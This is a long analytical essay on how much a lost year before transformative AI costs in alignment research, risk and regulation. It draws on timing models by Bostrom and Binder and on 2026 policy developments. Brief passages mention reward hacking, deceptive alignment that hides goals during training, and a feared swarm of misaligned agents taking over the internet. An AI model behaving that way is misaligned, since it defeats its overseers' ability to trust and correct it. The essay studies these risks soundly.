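Soares later argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers does not let it finish in about a quarter of the time. Newcomers with enough vision to lead research tend to start in a new direction. He saw no synergy between the research programmes of Yudkowsky and Christiano, and thought that the arrival of John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, had not sped up either of them. Collaborators and support staff might double a leading researcher's speed. Soares had tried several ways to get such people to lead research in the same direction, and failed. In his admittedly crude model, every approach succeeds after 30 years of study, so the solution arrives 30 years after the first person started, no matter how many others join.

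Several readers objected to fixing the time at 30 years. One assumed instead that each approach has a constant chance of succeeding each year and takes 30 years on average. If n researchers work on separate approaches, the first success then comes after an average of 30/n years, the same as if they had divided the work on one approach perfectly. Another reader noted that each approach might still need some minimum time before it could succeed.

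These two replies can be combined. If no approach can succeed in its first m years, and each has the same constant chance of succeeding afterwards, the overall chance of success depends only on n × (T − m). If everyone starts now, the exchange rate is

E = n / (T − m).

With 600 researchers on separate approaches, ten years left and no minimum duration for the research, one year is worth 60 added researchers, which is the linear rate. A five-year minimum raises this to 120, and a nine-year minimum to 600. Only a few of the 600 actually lead their own approaches, but this doesn't change the result as long as the same share of new recruits become leaders.

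Trying many approaches at once is also wasteful. Scherer (1966) considered ten approaches in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, each taking one period and having a 20% chance of working. A team that tries them all at once has an 89% chance of success after one period but pays for ten attempts. A team that tries them one at a time and stops at the first success may need up to ten periods, but it pays for only about four and a half attempts on average and can learn from each failure before the next attempt. Extra money cannot make the research take less time than a single attempt.

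In the forum thread *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, Nathan Helm-Burger suggested funding a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and assuming that perhaps 1% would succeed. If the teams succeed or fail independently, a hundred of them have a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance is lower if they share a mistaken assumption. A hundred teams would employ 400 people, equal to two-thirds of the number of technical researchers McAleese counted in 2025.

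Researchers might also build on each other's work more under different incentives. One commenter thought academic journals force people to build on earlier work by refusing to publish reinventions, while people on the alignment forums enjoy inventing their own frameworks and get more approval for it.

### Diminishing returns

A milder possibility is that every added researcher helps, but each helps less than the last. Let the field's output be R^k × T, where k is between 0 and 1. The exchange rate is then

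E = R / (kT),

which is the linear rate divided by k. The table applies it to 600 researchers with ten years left.

| k | Value of an extra year, in researchers | Researchers needed to replace a lost year | Extra years that match doubling the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | 60 | 67 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 141 | 4.1 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 416 | 1.5 |

Economists estimate the same exponent for research in general, and usually call it λ. When it is below 1, they speak of researchers "stepping on toes", because, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts it, parallel effort duplicates itself. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reviewed ways of fitting the standard equation,

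(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ,

where A is the level of technology, I is research effort, θ is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves. For the exchange rate only λ matters. If effort is constant, solving the equation shows that the technology reached after T years depends on effort and time only through I^λ × T, so β cancels.

In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (2020), Sequeira and Neves combined many published estimates of λ and found an average of only about 0.2, which would make a year worth 300 researchers. Estimates tend to be higher when economists measure effort by labour, which is closer to counting researchers. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias.

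The average may be too low for other reasons. If economists measure the wrong input, they will find that it barely affects progress, and λ will look small. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than leaving effort out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that it is hard to separate λ from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. A field of several hundred people with many unexplored approaches probably also duplicates less work than a whole country's research sector. For alignment, a λ of 0.5 seems at least as plausible as 0.2, but no one has estimated it.

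### Larger teams and larger fields

Studies of individual scientists also find diminishing returns. *Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) reports that a scientist's output grows less than proportionally with the number of collaborators, and suggests that large groups take a lot of effort to manage and are slower to produce results. Star scientists lost less efficiency as they added collaborators, so the exponent may depend partly on how good the research leaders are.

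Researchers disagree more about whether large teams are worse at producing new ideas. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, used data on more than 50 million teams to argue that small teams open up new directions while large ones develop existing ones. The usual measure counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute this finding to the measure. Larger teams cite more references, so a later paper is more likely to cite one of those references too. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until papers from teams of all sizes had reference lists of similar length, larger teams came out as more disruptive.

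Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, had found that small teams kept their advantage after accounting for the length of reference lists. They argued that counting only five years of citations can hide this advantage, because small teams' contributions take a decade or more to show. But in Huang and Xie's data, large teams also have the advantage with 30 years of citations, so short windows can't be the whole explanation. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references changes more than the length of the list. A second measure, which compares each paper with one reference at a time, also favoured large teams, and it was better at identifying Nobel Prize-winning papers and other recognised breakthroughs.

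None of this measures how quickly a field solves a problem. If small teams are better, funders can create more small teams, so the result affects how to organise recruits more than how many of them an extra year of timeline is worth. The delay that Lin and colleagues describe would matter more, because if other researchers take ten years to recognise an important idea, ideas published shortly before TAI may come too late to be used.

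The size of the whole field may have a similar effect. An immunologist's essay, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, describes Chu and Evans's analysis of 90 million papers. They found that progress does not keep pace with the volume of research, and that new papers have more trouble gaining attention in crowded fields. Alignment is tiny by comparison, but if it depends on replacing its early concepts, as Soares believes, rapid growth could make replacing them harder.

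### The case for late work

If most effective safety work will come late, as Christiano expected, early years matter much less. Systems close to being dangerous might show *reward hacking*, where a model earns its reward in ways its designers did not intend, or *deceptive alignment*, where it behaves well in training to hide other goals. He thought researchers could learn more about such failures by building and studying a system than by arguing about it in advance.

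Suppose a field of 600 researchers does 80% of its useful work in the last two of ten years. Losing one of the first eight years then removes 2.5% of the total, as much as 15 researchers produce over the decade. Losing one of the last two removes 40%, or the output of 240 researchers. If faster AI progress shortens the early period but not the final stage, a lost year is therefore worth 15 researchers, a quarter of the 60 implied by the linear rate.

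Soares considered this argument in an imagined dialogue with a conscientious capabilities researcher, who expects talent and money to pour into alignment once dangerous systems exist. Soares doubted that the final stage would last more than a few years. He expected several groups to make the key discoveries at about the same time, ideas to leak through publication and poor security, and someone to press ahead regardless. He also thought that even an influx of talent would fail if the remaining work was serial.

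He and Christiano could therefore agree that the last few years will contain most of the research and still disagree about how much an early year matters. Losing one can be fatal if late researchers need concepts that take decades to develop, but it matters little if they mainly need realistic systems to experiment on.

### Which alignment work is serial

Soares's rule of thumb is that alignment work is more parallel the closer it is to observing how current systems behave, since many people can make observations at once. That would make much of today's testing for dangerous behaviour relatively parallel. Work that needs new concepts, such as a theory of minds or of optimisation, is more serial. He placed much of modern alignment research in between, and interpretability is a good example. One commenter pointed out that researchers may have to work out how to interpret a new type of model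 in sequence, but once they have a method, many people can apply it.

Another commenter observed that engineering is much easier to divide up than mathematics, and that technology advances quickly in wartime. Someone replied that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, though large numbers of engineers could help once the right framework exists. If so, recruits who arrive before then add little unless they can help find the framework.

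Christiano's work on RLHF shows that experimental research can also involve long waits. He first wrote about it in 2015 and began experiments at OpenAI in 2017. That year he and a colleague tried it on an older type of language model, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, but the team didn't complete one until 2019. More engineers might have built the necessary infrastructure sooner, but the work also needed better language models, which additional alignment researchers could not have supplied.

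Faster AI progress would have shortened that last wait. If TAI comes a year sooner, research that needs better models loses less than a full year, because those models also arrive sooner. Theoretical work that takes years of thought loses the whole year, unless AI systems can do some of the thinking.

Soares therefore objected less to theoretical research that might advance capabilities than to mainstream alignment research that does. But he warned that if unusual research shortens timelines at all, it is more likely to shorten them a lot. One reader questioned whether researchers can put the serial work first, because they may need results from parallel work to learn which problems are serial. If so, giving up parallel research to save time could delay the start of the work that takes longest.

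## What a year is worth in lower risk, and what waiting costs

The linear exchange rate gives the number of researchers that match a year, but not how much either lowers the risk. To judge whether waiting a year is worthwhile, we need two more numbers. The *risk reduction*, b, is how much one more year before TAI lowers the probability of catastrophe. The *acceptable risk*, c, is how much extra probability of catastrophe someone would accept to avoid waiting that year. They are easy to confuse because people quote both as a percentage per year, but b is an empirical estimate, while c depends largely on a person's values. Waiting is worthwhile if b is greater than c.

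The earlier exchange rates set c at zero. If waiting has a cost, a lost year does less harm, and fewer researchers make up for it. The linear rate becomes

E = (R / T) × (b − c) / b.

With 600 researchers, ten years left, b at 1 percentage point and c at 0.1, a year is worth 54 researchers, compared with 60 if c were zero. If c is greater than b, the rate is negative, and bringing TAI forward is a benefit even if it adds no researchers. The formula assumes that research accounts for all of b. If half of b comes from other things, such as new laws, each researcher contributes half as much, and a year would be worth 120 researchers before subtracting c.

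### How much a year lowers the risk

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives one of the few explicit estimates of b. The paper concerns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and distinguishes two kinds of risk. *State risk*, such as the risk of nuclear war, accumulates as long as the world remains vulnerable. *Step risk* comes with a single transition, such as the arrival of superintelligence. A delay gives researchers time to reduce the step risk from AI, but state risk that an aligned superintelligence might have removed keeps accumulating.

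The estimate starts from a guess that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. This lies between Ord's 10% for the whole century, which already allows for serious safety efforts, and the 90% or more that might apply if nobody had worked on alignment. A second guess is that alignment would take about 50 years to solve, so each year lowers the risk by about 1 percentage point. Progress could slow as researchers run out of easy problems, or speed up as the field grows and it becomes clearer what the relevant systems will look like. The paper assumes these effects roughly cancel.

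State risk totals only about 0.003% a year. The paper uses Ord's estimates, which are 1 in 1,000 per century each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and lower for natural hazards. A year of alignment work therefore removes roughly 300 times as much risk as waiting that year adds.

New technologies other than AI are a bigger concern. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers add up to about 8% this century, nearly as much as his figure for AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that if these risks are higher than the risk from AI, building superintelligence sooner might reduce the total. But comparing the totals doesn't settle this, because 8% spread evenly over a century is only 0.08% a year, a twelfth of the risk that a year's alignment work removes. The timing of a particular technology could matter more. If a new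 kind of bioweapon would bring a 3% risk next year, and TAI could prevent it, delaying TAI until after the weapon arrives would offset the risk reduction from three years of alignment work.

A forum comment implies a much smaller b. It puts the value of each doubling of the period between understanding the basic shape of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and building superintelligence at 0.5 to 1% of the future. If that period would otherwise last L years, one more year adds log₂((L + 1) / L) doublings.

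| Length of the period | Value of one more year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 to 1% |
| 2 years | 0.3 to 0.6% |
| 5 years | 0.13 to 0.26% |
| 10 years | 0.07 to 0.14% |

If the period is ten years, the comment's b is about a tenth of the 2022 paper's. It also depends on when the period begins. Speeding up AI now shortens the period if today's language models already show the basic shape of AGI. Otherwise, losing a year now may do no harm by this measure.

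Both estimates are guesses, but dividing them among researchers gives a rough sense of what they imply. If the roughly 300 technical researchers in McAleese's 2022 count lowered the risk of existential catastrophe by 1 percentage point a year, each lowered it by 1 in 30,000 a year. If they lowered it by a tenth of a point, each researcher's share would be 1 in 300,000.

### When to stop waiting

A simple model shows how long to wait if the only aim is for humanity to survive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits a model of this kind to Binder, who published it in 2021. Suppose humanity faces a constant yearly chance δ of extinction from other causes. Deploying superintelligence at time t causes extinction with probability p(t), and otherwise ends all these dangers. The probability that humanity survives is

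W(t) = e^(−δt) × (1 − p(t)).

Differentiating this shows that waiting helps as long as

yearly fall in p > δ × (1 − p).

The right-hand side is the chance of extinction during the year multiplied by the chance that deployment would have gone well. If p falls continuously at a rate r, the best time to deploy is when it reaches

p* = δ / (δ + r).

Suppose the deployment risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so r is 0.105, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. Waiting for the first year lowers the deployment risk by 2 percentage points, while the background risk reduces the chance of survival by 0.08 points. The benefit of waiting shrinks as the deployment risk falls, and after 29 years, with that risk at 0.94%, it no longer exceeds the loss from background risk. Humanity's chance of survival is 96% if it deploys at that point, compared with 80% if it deploys immediately.

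A government that fears destruction in a war might put its own δ at 1%. It would deploy after about eight years, at a risk of 8.7%. If someone shared a new safety technique that cut the risk from 20% to 8%, the government would deploy immediately. That risk is slightly lower than 8.7%, so sharing the technique would do harm only if something better would have happened in those eight years, such as a more careful developer deploying first.

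### How much risk to accept for a year

In Binder's model, the only reason to hurry is to reduce other extinction risks. Most people have more reasons, because TAI might also cure diseases or make them richer. In a 2025 forum discussion, one commenter put the overall trade-off at about 0.1% existential risk per year of delay. Another thought this was far too high for society as a whole, because they doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% chance of extinction to get AGI a year earlier. They guessed that societies would endorse something closer to 0.01%.

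The two were discussing different trade-offs. The first commenter had assumed that the United States was already delaying powerful AI for many years to make it safe. In that case, waiting is itself risky, because an outside shock could let less careful people take over development. The commenter guessed that such a shock had about a 1% chance each year. If it raised the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, each year of waiting would add 0.1%. Without such shocks, the commenter would accept only about 0.002%, a fiftieth as much. The second commenter had no objection to 0.1% once that figure included the shocks.

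Most of the 0.1% is therefore the danger of waiting rather than a risk worth accepting for TAI's benefits. It also applies to a long, careful pause that might collapse. A field-builder who shortens the timeline today can't assume that the lost year would have been as dangerous.

The first commenter doubted that governments' behaviour reveals their real preferences. The commenter argued that governments tolerate nuclear risks they could reduce at some cost, and that they might refuse both to add 0.1% to the risk to get AGI earlier and to wait a year to remove 0.1%.

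A 0.002% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive is 164,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide on an ordinary day. Someone who expected TAI to prevent most deaths and cared only about people now alive would accept a much higher risk to get it a year sooner.

### Bostrom's estimate for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out how much higher. He takes a *person-affecting* standpoint, which counts the interests of existing people and ignores those of people who might be born later. He reasons that everyone now alive will eventually die without superintelligence, so he compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

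He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

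When waiting makes the launch safer, the best time depends on how quickly the risk falls. Bostrom assumes a constant yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r, the best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)).

A result of zero or less means launching immediately.

| Fall in risk each year | Starting at 5% | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
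|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom usually recommends a short wait or none, because waiting gains little if safety improves slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it improves quickly. He would also launch with a lot of risk remaining. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, he would launch when it reaches 18.6%.

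Changing what people value can greatly change the optimal wait before launch. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% of its level each year, the optimal wait in the basic model is zero. A 3% annual discount on future years of life raises it to 29 years, because the distant centuries that superintelligence might add count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops back to zero. It rises to 4.4 years if people also value each extra year less the more they already have.

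In a more detailed version, safety improves fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the actual system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, before slowing again. With an initial risk of 50%, Bostrom would pause for 1.3 years before deploying AGI. If he could also bring AGI forward, he would skip the five-year wait and keep the pause.

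For someone with these values and inputs, bringing AGI forward is a benefit, provided the pause still happens. If nobody pauses, the same inputs favour keeping the five years. Bostrom summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. A badly run pause might come too early, push development into secret programmes or become permanent.

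Tests can make a fixed pause unnecessary. In the same scenario, when developers don't know the initial risk, tests that sometimes reveal danger raise the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, tests shorten the wait by two years because developers can launch sooner when the system keeps passing.

### The death rate in the model

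The short waits depend heavily on the simplifying assumption that people die at a constant rate of 1/40 a year. That rate gives the right average remaining life, but it implies that about 200 million people will die in the first year. Bostrom puts the current number of deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than his formula assumes.

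With an actual death rate h, waiting a little longer raises life expectancy if

yearly fall in p > h × (1 − p) − m₁.

If the launch risk is 20%, Bostrom's death rate justifies waiting only if the risk falls by at least 1.9 percentage points a year. At today's death rate, a fall of half a point a year is enough. The 2022 paper's estimate of 1 point a year lies between these thresholds, so correcting the death rate changes the conclusion from launching immediately to waiting.

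People alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so 1% a year is a reasonable death rate for the next decade. At that rate, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.6 years instead of eight months. The correction is smaller when people discount the future and expect a better life after the launch, because much of the reason to hurry is then impatience. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, the best wait rises from nothing to about a year and a half.

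### Objections and replies

Most critics objected to the standpoint. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. He argued that counting only years of life is like letting a planner schedule the surgery without considering what the patient wants.

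Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting standpoint as a complete view, but it could be part of a better one, so its implications are worth knowing. Caring about one's children is a reason to wait, while caring about elderly parents is a reason to hurry. He agreed that a wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis, which he had put off.

Habryka thought the assumptions decided the answer in advance, because a huge gamble looks attractive if only the present generation matters and only AI can offer immortality. He added that earlier generations that reasoned this way would have risked everything on tiny chances of living forever. Bostrom answered that governments also give little weight to people who might live in the distant future, and that his earlier papers on the far future were even less like real policymaking. Another commenter supported Bostrom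 by citing a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He was confident that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. This is a strong objection to using the model for policy, because even a moderate concern for humanity's survival changes its results. If people value that survival as much as the long lives they hope to gain themselves, the yearly reduction in risk needed to justify waiting falls from 1.9 percentage points to about 1, at a launch risk of 20%.

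In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Launching with an 18.6% chance of killing everyone then counts the same as certainly killing 18.6% of people so that the rest can live for centuries. One critic objected that the certain killing would be horrible, and that risking everyone is even worse if future generations matter at all. Bostrom replied that the 97% limit shows only when life expectancy rises, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. He had added the later models partly because the first one left so much out. The critic was unconvinced, since launching at a high risk can still be the best choice under those models.

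A commenter called cousin_it objected that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as powerful people using AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Someone replied that servants have no economic use when machines do everything better, but cousin_it thought the powerful would still want to dominate others. If half of all failures were as bad as a success is good, a 20% risk would count as 30%. With the risk falling by a tenth each year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula would then rise from eight months to four and a half years.

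### Counting future generations

An impersonal standpoint also counts everyone who might live in the future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from this standpoint, very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. The table compares the two standpoints for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first two rows use Bostrom's formula, and the others use Binder's model.

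| What counts | Yearly loss while waiting | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 18.6% | 9 years |
| People now alive, more realistic death rate | 1% | 8% | 17 years |
| Humanity's survival, other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Humanity's survival, state risk only | 0.003% | 0.03% | 71 years |

The longer waits assume that safety keeps improving at the same rate for decades. If progress stopped at a risk of 5%, there would be little reason to wait beyond that point.

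At a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is at least nine years in every row. People with either standpoint should therefore regret losing a year if they expect TAI within five years and think the risk is that high. They disagree more when the risk is low. If it starts at 5%, launching immediately is best under Bostrom's formula, while someone who wants humanity to survive and faces a background risk of 0.1% should wait 16 years.

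### Half a billion dollars a day

Another estimate puts the value of a day's delay at about $0.5 billion. It counts only the extra day that people would live if a catastrophe came a day later, and leaves out any change in the probability of catastrophe. If catastrophe were certain, a day's delay would give 8.2 billion people one more day each, or about 22 million years of life, at $22 per year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the expected gain is 4.5 million years, at $111 each. This is a low price, similar to that of a charity that saves a child for $5,000 and gives them another 45 years of life.

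The estimate leaves out two effects that could easily be larger. Safety work during the extra day may reduce the risk, but people whom a successful TAI would have saved also die that day. The table assumes that the risk is 20% and falls by 1 percentage point a year, and that a successful TAI would prevent all 170,000 deaths a day.

| Effect of one day's delay | Years of life, if each life saved gains 40 years | If each gains 1,400 years |
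|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe comes a day later | +4.5 million | +4.5 million |
| A catastrophe becomes less likely | +9 million | +314 million |
| People die before TAI can save them | −5.4 million | −190 million |
| Total | +8 million | +128 million |

At $111 per year of life, the day is worth about $0.9 billion in the first case and $14 billion in the second. If the risk falls by only 0.1 percentage points a year, the gain in the first case disappears and the second case becomes a loss of about 155 million years of life, so the $0.5 billion estimate is not a safe lower bound.

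Half a billion dollars a day is also a poor guide to how much a field-builder should pay to make up for a lost day. It comes to $183 billion a year, which would employ 730,000 researchers at $250,000 each. But a field of 600 researchers does only about 1.6 researcher-years of work in a day, which would cost about $410,000 to replace.

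## What a year buys besides alignment research

Even if added researchers replace the alignment research lost with a year, they don't replace the other work people would have done in that time. Legislators would have passed laws, security engineers would have made AI models harder to steal, and governments might have reached an agreement. A model that counts only researcher-years gives all of this a value of zero, so it underestimates the value of a year.

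Suppose each researcher-year lowers the probability of catastrophe by m, and an extra year lowers it by a further q through everything other than research. The exchange rate becomes

E = (R × m + q) / (T × m) = R / T + q / (T × m).

m doesn't cancel out as it did in the linear model, so the exchange rate now depends on how well research works. When research achieves less, it takes more researchers to make up for lost laws and agreements. With 600 researchers, ten years left and a q of 0.1 percentage points, a lost year is worth 66 researchers if the field's research lowers the risk by 1 point a year. If it lowers the risk by only 0.1 points a year, half of the year's benefit comes from other things, and a lost year is worth 120 researchers, as in the previous section.

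### Rules that start on a fixed date

A year gives laws that have already passed time to take effect, which is the clearest example of something added researchers can't replace. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, a safety law for the largest AI developers, on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirement for annual independent audits starts only on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the audit requirement starts 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later.

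New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, usually within 72 hours, but it does not require audits. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). The EU has moved its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

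The table shows how long each rule would have been in force when TAI arrived.

| Rule | Start date | TAI in July 2027 | TAI in July 2028 | TAI in July 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, frameworks and incident reports | 1 January 2027 | 6 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| EU, first high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | Not in force | 7 months | 19 months |
| Illinois, independent audits | 1 January 2028 | Not in force | 6 months | 18 months |
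| EU, remaining high-risk duties | 2 August 2028 | Not in force | Not in force | 11 months |

If TAI would have arrived in July 2028, losing a year means it arrives before the Illinois audit requirement starts. Hiring more alignment researchers, whether 60 or 6,000, doesn't change when the requirement starts.

Accelerating TAI by a years makes it arrive before a rule takes effect only if it would otherwise have arrived within a years after the rule's start date. The expected loss is the probability of that multiplied by the rule's reduction in risk. If there is a 10% chance that TAI would have arrived in 2028, and audits lower the risk by 1 percentage point, losing a year raises the expected risk by 0.1 points, the value of q used above. Losing a week raises it by about 0.002 points. Someone sure that TAI won't arrive before 2040 would expect no loss from this rule, though losing a year could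 still mean that TAI arrives before some law not yet written takes effect.

The 1 point figure is invented, and most of these rules probably do less. Checks on recruitment software hardly affect the risk of a catastrophe, and a published safety framework helps only if someone acts on it. Start dates can also change. The first EU duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, so postponing them removed 16 months of regulation without any change in AI timelines. A federal law could override the state rules altogether. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. People who work on policy can influence such decisions, so a policy recruit may make up for some of what is lost with a year of timeline, even if an alignment researcher can't.

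### Calendar time, people and warnings

Future laws depend on triggering events as well as time. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called recent incidents with AI systems a "warning shot". Even after a warning, legislation is slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In Illinois, the first audits come nearly 18 months after the governor's signature, which itself followed drafting and debate.

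If faster AI progress brings both the warning and TAI forward by a year, legislators have as long to respond as before. If progress speeds up only after the warning, they lose time when it would have been most useful. An extra year before the warning may therefore be worth much less for legislation than an extra year after it.

Enforcement mainly needs people. New York's AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit that November.

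Outside auditing also needs people, methods and access. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has argued that the Illinois audits lack credentialed auditors, a standard method and agreed standards of evidence, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Technology companies have an interest in making audits look impractical, but the shortage seems real. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that New York has announced a centre where 80 researchers will test AI systems. If they all worked there full-time, they would equal 13% of the technical safety researchers McAleese counted in 2025. But the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. Of the uses of time discussed here, auditing would probably benefit most from added safety researchers,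 because many of them already know how to test models. They would still need a law or a company's consent to see unreleased ones.

Information security depends mostly on engineers. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems in 2026, according to Diario TI. This doesn't show how many remain, but it suggests that more staff could have done a lot of work sooner. Other protections, such as replacing hardware, take time no matter how many people a company employs. An extra year also gives thieves more time to steal a model.

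An agreement between states needs willing governments, which neither researchers nor an extra year can guarantee. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, after Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Donald Trump refused and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Yet the White House took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A serious accident might change both governments' minds faster than years of talks. A few specialists could do much of the work of planning how each side would verify the other's compliance before then, so that negotiators could act quickly.

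Public understanding can also change suddenly. Alberto thought that worries about AI safety had become mainstream after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and AI systems carried out several hacks. But people need longer to make an informed decision than to become alarmed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes an open letter, signed by more than 50,000 people, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". Nobody knows whether one more year would produce that consensus or buy-in.

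Defences against misuse need specialists to develop them and calendar time for everyone else to adopt them. A software fix protects only the computers that have it, and factories have to produce a vaccine before people can receive it. The same defences would help against AI systems that attack on their own. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. But more time also lets dangerous abilities spread to more people, which hurts defenders.

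### The calls for more time in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They feared that automated AI research could make progress too fast to understand or control. The statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, lists three uses for extra time: to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". At least two of these go well beyond alignment research.

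The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down if necessary but did not ask for a pause. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a similar aim. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as wanting enough time "for society to harden" around new AI capabilities.

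Alignment is more central in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He also wanted time for public deliberation. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, lists better operations, interpretability and testing among his other uses for the extra time. Because laws take time to pass, he wanted companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime.

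In November he proposed a way to add time late in development. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, but the wait wouldn't apply to safety work. If four such models came before TAI, 90-day waits would add up to 360 days. The real delay would be shorter if developers could make progress with their older models while they waited.

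Others consider a year or two far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. If he is right, one lost year may matter less than whether governments can agree on a long slowdown.

### How extra time can hurt

Amodei's figures suggest that even one extra year would be hard to get. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies with a nine-month lead delay their work by a year while Chinese developers continue as before, they end up three months behind. Amodei hopes to preserve the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China and preventing the theft of models. Lifland instead concludes that a long slowdown probably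 requires an international agreement.

This problem applies to delays by one country or company. A field-building programme that brings TAI forward by a week for everyone doesn't change who is ahead. Avoiding that acceleration therefore gains a week without helping rivals catch up.

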